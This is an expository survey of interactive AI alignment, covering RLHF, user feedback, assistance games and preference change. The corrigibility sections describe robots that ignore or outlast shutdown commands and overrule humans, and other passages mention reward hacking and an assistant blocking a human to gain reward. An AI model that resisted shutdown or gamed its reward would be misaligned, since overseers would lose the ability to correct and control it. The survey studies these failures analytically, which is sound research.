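# Interactive AI alignment: how users and AI systems adjust to each other through repeated feedback

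## What interactive alignment is and how its loop works

Interactive alignment means adjusting an AI system to what a person wants while that person is using it. The user asks for something, evaluates the result, and corrects or approves it. The system takes any correction into account in its next answer, and the cycle repeats. Alignment in the wider sense is the effort to make AI systems produce the outcomes people intend without harmful side effects. Developers do much of that work by training a system before release, and interactive alignment happens afterwards. Research on interactive alignment comes partly from machine learning, which supplies the training methods, and partly from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

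Users also change. They learn which requests work, come to expect more or less of the system's answers, and may pick up opinions from them. The adjustment therefore forms a loop, which can bring the system closer to what the user wanted or change the system, the user or both in ways that nobody would have chosen at the start.

### Training on feedback before release

The standard way to train a language model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on questions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally,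 the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The score is a reward signal, a number that training tries to raise as a stand-in for what people want. No stand-in is perfect, and a model that pushes hard enough on the score will find answers that score well without being good. That failure is known as reward hacking. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty for straying from the starting model, so training maximises

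$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model it started from. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another: for each possible answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average using the new probabilities. If the starting model split its bets evenly between two answers and the trained model gives one of them 90 percent, the divergence is about 0.37. With no change it is zero. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point and a small one lets it chase the score.

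In this set-up the prompts come from a fixed dataset. The model's answer has no effect on the next prompt, as Lambert points out, and the people who compared answers need never use the finished product. Ordinary RLHF does involve some repetition, since labs buy preference data in weekly batches and Meta's collection for its Llama 2 model went through 14 stages. Repetitive labelling may also shift the labellers' own preferences, which Lambert lists as an open question. But the model's answer doesn't influence the next request from the person who has to use that answer.

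### One user and a coding assistant

That link appears when feedback continues during use. Suppose a user types "Write me a TODO app" to a coding assistant. The request doesn't specify the programming language, the device or most of the features, so the assistant guesses and produces a web page with a box for new tasks and a delete button. The user adds three tasks, closes the page, reopens it and finds them gone. The user realises only then that the app has to store tasks, and asks for that.

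The assistant's second version works but relies on an outside software library. The user wants to understand the code, so they ask the assistant to avoid libraries in this and all future projects. The assistant saves a note. A week later, the same user starts a new conversation and asks for a shopping list. This time the request is four sentences long and mentions storage up front. The assistant reads the note and avoids libraries. The first attempt works, and the user clicks the thumbs-up without reading the code. Some months later, the company trains a new version of the assistant on a large batch of conversations, which may include this one.

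The assistant's behaviour changed in more than one place along the way. Its answer in round $t$ is a draw from

$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid m, h_t\,)$$

where $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the saved memory and $\theta$ the weights. During the first conversation only $h_t$ grew. Researchers call this in-context learning: the model behaves differently because the corrections are part of its input, while the weights stay as they were. The note changed $m$. The company's training run changed $\theta$.

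| Where the change sits | How it gets there | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The user's requests and corrections become part of the input | Until the conversation ends or outgrows the input | This user, in this conversation |
| Saved memory | The system stores a note and inserts it into later conversations | Until someone edits or deletes the note | This user, in every conversation |
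| The weights | The developer trains on feedback | Until later training overrides it | Everyone who uses that version |

A misunderstanding inside one conversation wastes a few minutes of one user's time. A mistaken saved note affects that user's work from one project to the next, possibly unnoticed. Companies that update live products from user feedback change the model's weights, so a bad lesson the model learns this way affects people who never gave the feedback.

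The user changed too. They got better at wording requests. Their standards also shifted, since they required storage only after a version without it failed. When judging outputs causes such a shift, researchers call it criteria drift, a term that *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) credits to Shankar and colleagues. The user also came to trust the assistant enough to stop checking the code. Their beliefs may have changed as well, because a user who hears the assistant's views on good programming for long enough may adopt them. Controlled experiments have tested whether AI changes people's judgement in this way.

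Better wording is a clear benefit. Trust is harder to assess because it is warranted only if the code is sound. Trust also alters the feedback. The system receives the same click whether or not the user has read the code, although a thumbs-up from someone who has read it is more informative.

### Where the idea comes from

Research on such loops is much older than chatbots. Fails and Olsen introduced the term *interactive machine learning* to human-computer interaction in 2003, with a tool called Crayons. Users painted strokes on an image to mark foreground and background, saw at once how the program divided the picture, and painted more where it had gone wrong. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) later described the model updates in this approach as rapid (the model changes right after the user's input), focused (one aspect changes) and incremental (the change is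 small). A parallel line of work came from reinforcement learning. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches a program act and rates its behaviour live. In the formal version given in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), the trainer has an internal function $H$ that assigns −1, 0 or +1 to each action in each situation. The program learns an estimate of $H$ and picks the action with the highest estimated value. People react with a delay, so the program also has to work out which earlier action a rating was for, a step that *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) treats as a separate module. In 2018 Warnell and colleagues used a deep neural network to estimate $H$, and their program outperformed its trainers at the task. Lambert counts TAMER among the first methods that resemble modern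 RLHF, though TAMER's trainer watched the program as it learned and saw it respond to earlier ratings.

### What the system learns from

The early experiments also showed that people's feedback is biased. Amershi and colleagues recount Thomaz and Breazeal's finding that people who train a program by reward give much more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone confirmed this and found that the imbalance can unintentionally teach a program to avoid its goal. In one of their tasks, users taught a simulated frog to reach water. Reaching the water ended the exercise, and with it the praise, so a program that maximized its long-term reward could do better by staying away. Asking for more feedback can also cause problems. When Cakmak and colleagues had a robot constantly question its teachers, some reported losing track of what they were teaching.

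Everyday users give feedback in a looser form. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback consists of signs that a system reads from behaviour, such as a correction or a deleted edit. Researchers do not all put the boundary in the same place. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, file natural-language conversation under explicit feedback, together with rankings and written principles, and count discarded options as implicit. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats remarks inside a chat as implicit, presumably because the user types them to get a better answer and not to grade the last one. It adopts a classification by Don-Yehiya and colleagues that has one positive kind, praise, and four negative ones:

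- rephrasing the request
- saying that the answer was wrong
- saying that it was wrong and how to fix it
- asking for information the answer left out

Feedback that includes a fix, such as the request for a to-do app without the library, is the most useful kind for a developer but not the most common. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports that studies of recorded chats have found explicit corrections in only a minority of turns, and that most of the usable signal comes from short retries and terse follow-ups. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and brief replies are sparse and noisy.

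The scarcity of feedback is one reason to look at behaviour that takes the user no effort. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected 1,336 multi-turn questions from 59 crowdworkers, recorded their mouse movements, and used webcams to track where they looked on the answers. A reward model with these signals predicted the workers' preferences correctly 64 percent of the time, against 55 percent from the text alone. When the team used the signals to tune eight language models, the relative improvement in answer quality nearly tripled. The gain is substantial, but it starts from a weak baseline and comes from paid workers on a data-collection website, who may well read differently from someone trying to finish a job.

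Feedback also becomes outdated as the model changes. Data is on-policy when the version of the model being trained produced it. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), an answer that the model wrote in round $k$ is on-policy in that round and off-policy when the developer reuses it in a later one. Lambert notes that people who work on preference data use the term more loosely, for any answers from the same edition of the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing effort and up-to-date data. Some methods have the model write new answers at every step, which can take 60 percent of the computing effort. Direct preference optimisation uses less computing and trains on a fixed set of comparisons, but these become outdated as the model moves away from the version that wrote the answers.

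For an assistant in daily use, a complaint from February may concern a fault that June's version no longer has, or come from a user who has since changed. The user who wrote the five-word request for a to-do app would rate an answer differently by the time they wrote four careful sentences a week later. Data counts as on-policy if it comes from the current model, whether or not the rater has changed, so on-policy data can still contain ratings that the user would no longer give.

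### Two frameworks for alignment during use

In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of what a user and a system need to agree on. They start from a cycle of three steps: the user gives input, the system acts on it, and the user assesses the output and decides what to do next. In older software, an input triggers a specific operation, such as deleting a word. With modern AI, the user describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the system, so there is more to misunderstand. Terry and colleagues match each step with a kind of alignment and illustrate all three with a to-do app.

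**Specification alignment** is agreement on what to produce. Before writing any code, the assistant describes the app it plans to build, which will use JavaScript and HTML and have functions to add and delete items. The user confirms or refines this description until reasonably sure that the system has understood. The concept covers only how the system interprets the request, so an image generator that draws beautifully but leaves out half of what the user asked for has poor specification alignment.

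**Process alignment** is agreement on how to produce the output. The assistant says which libraries and coding style it will use, and the user can object, as the user in the example above did. When a process is too opaque for a user to control directly, a simplified substitute can help. Liu and colleagues built a tool that writes data-processing code, translates it into plain-language steps, lets the user edit them, and generates new code from the edited steps.

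**Evaluation alignment** means helping the user judge the result. The assistant might run the app in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where errors do no damage, or add comments to the code. Terry and colleagues distinguish verification, where the user confirms that the app does what it should, from comprehension, which is more demanding. A user can see that tasks are still there after closing and reopening the page without understanding how the code stores them.

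This can all happen after the system acts. Letting the assistant write something and correcting it afterwards is quicker when its first guess is usually close. But the user should be able to check the system's interpretation first if actions are expensive, unsafe or impossible to undo.

Terry and colleagues contrast their approach with RLHF, which they class as non-interactive because it adjusts the model rather than letting the end user adjust it during use. Their evidence is case studies that apply the categories to existing products. These show that the categories fit real systems but don't measure how much better users do with them. They also set aside AI safety, deceptive AI and systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions, which makes the framework more useful for designing good loops than for identifying bad ones.

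Terry and colleagues also describe changes in the user, mostly as learning what the tool can do. For example, an assistant may warn that it cannot write code in a certain programming language. The image generator Midjourney has a command that turns an uploaded picture into four sample prompts, and another that highlights which words of a prompt mattered most. Users can learn from both how to word their prompts. Terry and colleagues call this bidirectional alignment, a term they take from Shen and colleagues, who base their whole framework on it.

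Shen and colleagues reviewed 411 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, selected from an initial 34,213. They define bidirectional alignment as two connected processes. "Aligning AI to Humans" covers how people specify what they value and how developers train, steer and customise systems accordingly. "Aligning Humans to AI" covers how people's thinking and behaviour adjust to AI, including their mental picture of how a system works, their trust in it and how they divide work with it. Shen and colleagues use the second label to mean helping people understand, criticise, collaborate with and adapt to AI, although it can sound as if people ought to give way to machines.

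Still, the category is very broad. It includes both learning to spot an AI's errors and AI's effects on creativity, privacy and social norms, some of which are undesirable. Bidirectional alignment is best read as the name of a subject, whether or not the changes it covers are improvements. A literature review of this kind can show which topics researchers have studied, but not how large any of the changes are. This one found little work on implicit feedback or on customising AI interactively.

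The two frameworks share contributors (Michael Terry and Meredith Ringel Morris worked on both) and differ mainly in scale. Terry and colleagues look at one user, one task and one turn of the cycle, and ask whether the user got the intended outcome. Shen and colleagues look at individuals and societies over years, include people who never use the system, and take human values as the target. An app that quietly copies other people's contact details can therefore meet the first standard by delighting its user, yet fail the second. Terry and colleagues also treat human change as an aid to getting the task done, while Shen and colleagues treat it as half of their subject.

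In practice, researchers combine these accounts. For example, *DoubleAgents* (2025), which describes a system for delegating work to AI agents, takes ongoing co-adaptation from Shen and colleagues and the division into specification, process and evaluation from Terry and colleagues. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026) lists interactive alignment as one topic within a programme on bidirectional alignment. It seems right to treat interactive alignment as the narrower idea.

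### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writing on this subject often does not distinguish between the claims that the AI adapts to the user, that the user adapts to the AI, and that each change contributes to the other. These claims need different tests.

An AI adapts to its user if its outputs change because of that user's feedback. An experimenter can test this by holding the human side constant, for example by giving the system a fixed script of corrections and comparing its answers with and without them. A user adapts to the AI if their requests, standards, trust or beliefs change because of its outputs. An experimenter can test this with a frozen model by measuring users before and after they use it and comparing them with a group that did not.

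Mutual adaptation requires a loop in which a change in the user alters their feedback, the altered feedback changes the system, and the changed system affects the user again. Both sides can change without forming such a loop, as when a user learns better prompts from a colleague while the company improves the model with other people's data.

Wekinator, a music program from the early literature, comes close to a full loop in which user and system adjust to each other. Amershi and colleagues describe how students used it to build instruments by pairing gestures with sounds, from which a neural network learned to produce sounds for other gestures. When the students heard the results, they learned to recognise noise in their examples and supplied clearer ones. Some also adjusted their goals to match what the program could manage. A professional cellist using the program discovered that her bowing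 was less precise than she had thought. These observations come from one class and one musician, with no comparison group, so they cannot establish how much each side contributed. Amershi and colleagues argue that such tight coupling makes the two influences hard to separate anyway.

The students' adjusted goals create a problem that more data would not solve. The instruments matched what the students wanted at the end, but some did not match what they had wanted at the beginning. Summarising the philosophical literature, Shen and colleagues say that revealed preferences are an unreliable guide to what people really want, partly because preferences adapt to circumstances. An interactive loop can raise measured satisfaction by improving the system or by lowering the person's aims, and a rating taken at the end does not distinguish between the two.

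Few studies are designed to observe users and AI systems adapting to each other. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) sorted 50 works by who adapts to whom. In 23 of them, neither side adapted because the design allowed only a single exchange. Only the AI adapted in 8, for instance by learning preferences from a user's edits. Only the person adapted in 12, for instance by learning where the AI tends to go wrong. Both adapted in 7. The short duration of most studies may be a more important limitation. Only 11 of the 50 followed people beyond one episode, and slow changes in standards or trust cannot show up in one sitting.

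Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover the range of mechanisms, and they included benchmarks and other resources in which no adaptation could occur, so the 7 in 50 does not estimate how common mutual adaptation is, in research or in life. The proportion depends heavily on which works are selected. In an earlier review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) found two-way adaptation in about 84 percent of their papers, but they had searched for it and required it for inclusion. They also found the vocabulary unreliable. The prefix "co-" sometimes means "mutual" and sometimes only "collaborative", and a few papers they kept for comparison use the terms co-adaptation or mutual adaptation for an agent that adapts to a person who does not change.

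## Models of an assistant that learns what a person wants

It is hard to observe a user and an AI system adapting to each other, but easier to calculate what each should do. The best-known mathematical model for this is the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the game its standard form. They call the players the human and the robot, though the robot can be any software. The game has these parts:

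- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ that the world can be in
- a set of actions for each player, $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$
- a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ for how likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions
- a set $\Theta$ of preferences the human might have, of which $\theta$ is the actual one
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the same for both players
- a distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over starting states and preferences, which both players know
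- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Only the human observes $\theta$ at the start. In every round, both the human and the robot see the state, act, and see what the other did. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$.

In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always the human's reward, and learning changes only its estimate of that reward. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and infers the reward they are pursuing. A robot that adopted a coffee drinker's inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself.

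Games between two players with different information are extremely hard to solve in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify this one by imagining a single coordinator who knows everything except $\theta$. In each round the coordinator gives the human a rule ("if your preference is this, do that") and gives the robot an action. The problem then has one decision-maker with incomplete information, which researchers call a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so it has $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ states. The robot can also forget most of the history. It needs only the current state and its belief $b$, a probability for each possible $\theta$, which it updates after each human action by Bayes' rule:

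$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \;\propto\; b_t(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H_t \mid s_t, b_t, \theta)$$

The last factor is the probability that a human with preference $\theta$ would have done what this human just did. To compute it, the robot needs a model of human behaviour, and errors in that model can lead it to infer the wrong preference.

The coordinator still has a huge number of rules to choose from, because each rule must cover every $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the human's full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Its method also does not require the human to be perfectly rational.

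### Why teaching can beat acting well

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the human's side with an example about office supplies. The human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

When $\theta = 0.49$, the human very slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00 together, the robot infers that the human values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

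Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a programmed human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to find high-reward squares on its own. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A teaching demonstrator visited several good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and performed better after the teaching demonstrations. However, both players were programs, and the theory assumes that they can agree on a strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in practice. For example, a user who makes one paperclip and one staple for an assistant that expects expert behaviour has to know how the assistant will interpret that choice.

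### When asking is worth the trouble

Suppose a user requests a report, and the assistant believes with probability 0.7 that they want a short one and with probability 0.3 that they want a long one. The right length is worth +10 and the wrong length −10. Writing a short report without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Asking first subtracts 1 for the user's time and annoyance, so if the user's answer is always right, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the assistant has confidence $p$ in its best guess, acting on that guess is worth $20p - 10$, which reaches 9 at $p = 0.95$. The assistant should therefore ask when it is less than 95 percent sure.

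Users don't always know what they want before they see it, so let the answer be right only with probability $q$. If the assistant follows the answer, asking is worth $10q - 10(1-q) - 1 = 20q - 11$.

| Chance that the answer is right | Value of asking | Asking pays below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 7 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 3 | 0.65 |

If the user's answers are 90 percent reliable, the assistant should still ask, and should believe a user who says "long": by Bayes' rule, the probability of "short" falls from 0.7 to 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21. If they are 70 percent reliable, it should write the short report without asking, because the expected loss is 3 points without the question and 4 with it. Asking is worthwhile only if the reliability of the answer, $q$, exceeds the probability that the assistant's own guess is right, $p$, by more than 0.05. An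 answer less reliable than that guess could never change the assistant's decision, so asking would lose a point for nothing.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same logic to shutdown. A robot can take an action worth $U$ to the human, switch itself off for 0, or propose the action and let the human veto it. If the human vetoes exactly the harmful actions, proposing is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, which is never less than acting or switching off. With the report's odds and no penalty for proposing, proposing is worth 7 and acting is worth 4. Proposing has no advantage if the robot is certain about $U$, and it can be worse than the alternatives if the human makes mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)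 extends the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on five statistics.

### People who are still finding out what they want

The human in an assistance game knows $\theta$ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option to the robot, the robot picks either that option or another, and only the person sees the payoff. Chan and colleagues measure regret, which is how much lower the total payoff is than if the best option had been picked every time.

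A robot can help someone who already knows the best option by picking whatever they suggest most often, and mistakes then stop accumulating. The same rule can fail badly with someone who is still learning what they like. Suppose a person tries a new desk layout, has one bad day with it and goes back to the familiar one. The robot counts their suggestions, treats the familiar layout as the favourite and settles on it. Neither of them tries the new layout again, although it may be better on average. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with a person who always picks whatever has worked best so far. This is a small case of lock-in, a lasting state in which one belief or preference dominates and is hard to dislodge.

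A better robot tries every option from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise picks the option the person has suggested most. Chan and colleagues prove that this robot's average regret falls to zero if the person is always most likely to suggest the option with the best record so far.

People who learn better on their own are not always easier for a robot to help. Under a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, the person repeats an option that just succeeded and switches at random after a failure. This works poorly alone, because the person abandons even the best option whenever it fails once. But each suggestion the person makes shows the robot whether the last option succeeded, so the robot can learn which option is best. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. More generally, teams did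 better when the person's early choices revealed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82 with regret). A user who reacts plainly to each output may be more useful to an assistant than one who privately weighs up the whole history.

The simulations also showed that assistance can do harm when the robot has the wrong model of how a person learns. One simulated person usually chose the option that had been best so far and sometimes chose at random. Assistance raised this person's total reward by 2.13 when the robot had the right model of how they learned, but lowered it by 3.95 when the robot assumed they already knew their preferences. Under that assumption, assistance was worse than no assistance for four of the five learning strategies. The simulations used simple programs and an environment that didn't change, and Chan and colleagues leave open how far the findings apply to real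 people.

### AssistanceZero

Early assistance games had around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, the human sees the blueprint of a house, and the assistant helps build it without seeing the blueprint. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten block types (counting air), and either player can move, place a block or break one. A correct placement or removal earns +1 and an incorrect one −1.

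Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts behaviour directly from rewards. Most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The best of several improved versions built 7 percent of the house. One improvement was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because an assistant could then gain reward by stopping the human from building.

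Their own method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible continuations before each move. A simulation requires knowing what happens next and whether it is good, and here both depend on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero fills the gap with a neural network that has four outputs:

- which actions look promising
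- how much reward to expect from here on
- how likely each block type is at each place in the finished house
- what the human will do next

The planner uses the last two to simulate the human's moves and estimate rewards. If the network puts the chance of stone in some spot at 80 percent, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The assistant can therefore build where it is fairly sure and wait elsewhere. During training, the network learns to match the planner's choices and to predict the rewards, blueprints and human actions that actually occurred. The trained assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the simulated human placed or broke from 200 to 158. It did just as well with the planner switched off after training, so its lead over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

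Training also required a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Those that only maximised reward built far too fast, and one finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 percent for real people. Those that only imitated recordings of five people were too slow. The team chose one that combines imitation with planning, which finished 26 percent in the same time.

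Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained using only counterparts of the RLHF stages that come before reinforcement learning. They trained this assistant to predict human building actions, then fine-tuned it on recordings of an expert helper. With the simulated human, it built about 3 percent of the house, while AssistanceZero built about 26 percent. They did not train a reward model on people's comparisons, arguing that nobody could sensibly judge whether a single step left is better than a step up. AssistanceZero therefore did better than imitation in this game, but whether it would do better than full RLHF is still untested.

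In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in an order that varied between participants. They did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. It can do this without any change to its weights because it takes the history of play as input.

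Each participant worked from an assigned blueprint, so they had no reason to revise what they wanted. The study is good evidence that an assistant can infer a fixed goal that it hasn't been told from a person's behaviour, but it did not test goals that form as the person works.

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the blueprint with a written task, the simulated builder with a language model that plays the user, and the block count with another model that judges the finished conversation. A coding assistant could be scored on tests the user cannot see, which would reward it for fixing bugs the user had missed. Researchers have since run user studies of trained assistants that ask questions.

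### Preferences that change

The first mathematical guarantees for learning to play an assistance game over many rounds arrived in 2026. In the version studied by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human may have a different preference $\theta^{(t)}$ in each round. The human acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. They start without a shared language, so they also have to learn what each action signals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies chosen in hindsight:

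$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^{(t)}_H, \pi^{(t)}_A; \theta^{(t)})$$

They give efficient algorithms for which this gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ when $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, so in the long run the pair is guaranteed about 63 percent of the best possible average. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. The gap grows roughly like $T^{3/4}$, or like $\sqrt{T}$ if the players agree beforehand on a code for the human to announce a change of strategy.

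In the proof, the human should rarely change what their signals mean, and the assistant should adjust quickly when the human does. This division is sensible, but the human in the theorem follows a demanding algorithm that no user would run.

The theorem's guarantee holds for any pattern of changing preferences, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. It fails if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. With three possible preferences and only two signals, the adversary can hold the players to half of the available reward, while the best fixed pair would have earned at least two thirds, so they lose at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. This is a worst case, since real users don't pick their preferences to defeat an assistant. But the user in the to-do app example wanted storage because of what the assistant had built,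 and the guarantee doesn't cover preferences that respond to play, so preferences that the AI itself alters need separate models.

### When the assistant's model is wrong

In the report example, suppose the assistant assumes that the user's answers are right 95 percent of the time when the true figure is 60 percent. It expects asking to be worth 8, but asking is worth only 1, so it would have done better to write the short report and get 4. More questions of the same sort would not reveal the error unless the assistant also considered that its 95 percent figure might be wrong.

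Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every standard model of how preferences lead to behaviour is wrong, because people are more complicated than any of them. They work out how far behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Even with a correct model, several rewards may fit the same behaviour equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses this problem together with that of wrong models.

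In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) applies the objection to the off-switch result. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error flips a sign and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$, which makes the risky action look better whatever $\theta$ is. The human can order the safe action or a shutdown, but a robot with the error ignores both, because no information about $\theta$ could change its choice. The −50 outcome occurs in 5 percent of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human would do better not to play.

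The off-switch theorem remains valid, but it doesn't apply to a robot with a sign error because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. Carey points out that people want a shutdown button for cases in which other safeguards have failed. If the robot must obey a shutdown command regardless of its calculations, the expected value rises to 0.9. This requirement still fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey therefore calls for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to avoid.

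Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, partly agree. They find that shutdown can fail even without a programming error. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human rejects the first proposal with a shutdown command, the robot does better to stay on and propose something else. Adding a "wait" button solves that problem. Human mistakes and the burden of asking create other problems, because a robot that accounts for them will sometimes overrule the human or act without asking. But the robots in their examples mostly pause or behave cautiously, and are unlikely to go ahead with a plan the human has rejected. Freedman and Gleave conclude that a system that doesn't always obey shutdown commands can still come close enough to be useful.

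The discussion under their post includes a more direct reply to Carey, that any method can fail if implemented wrongly and that the inventors of assistance games never claimed otherwise. This is fair, but it doesn't address how to protect against a wrong implementation. Some participants suggest giving the assistant many models of human behaviour and keeping it uncertain about which is right. In the report example, this would mean allowing several values of $q$. This helps if one of the models is roughly correct, but Carey doubts that designers could cover everything that might matter.

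Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an assistant loses its reason to defer once it has learned all it can, a problem they call fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such a system might ask many questions, but not whether anyone wants the paperclips. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown separately from the task, as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on what the robot is helping with. The robot's obedience to the stop would then not depend on its being unsure about the task.

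## Models of AI that changes users' preferences and beliefs

Assistance games lose their guarantees when the assistant's actions change what the person wants. The designer must then decide whether the AI should serve the person's original preferences or the changed ones. An AI can also change people's beliefs, but many beliefs are true or false, so researchers can at least model whether talking to an AI brings people closer to the truth.

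### Reward functions that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions in reinforcement learning. An ordinary MDP has states, actions, a rule for what happens next and a single reward function. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has states of the world, as an assistance game does, but only the AI acts. Its other parts describe the person:

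- a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states that the person can be in
- a rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ for how the world and the person change
- a reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ for each cognitive state $\theta$

A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change the person's cognitive state in the next step, and the person may score the same event differently in different states. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and some weeks later asks it for a burger. The model represents both wishes but does not rank them.

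Carroll and colleagues argue that treating $\theta$ as part of the world state, which turns the model back into an ordinary MDP, doesn't remove the need to choose whose judgement counts at each step. The usual way of writing such a model implicitly uses the person's judgement at the time.

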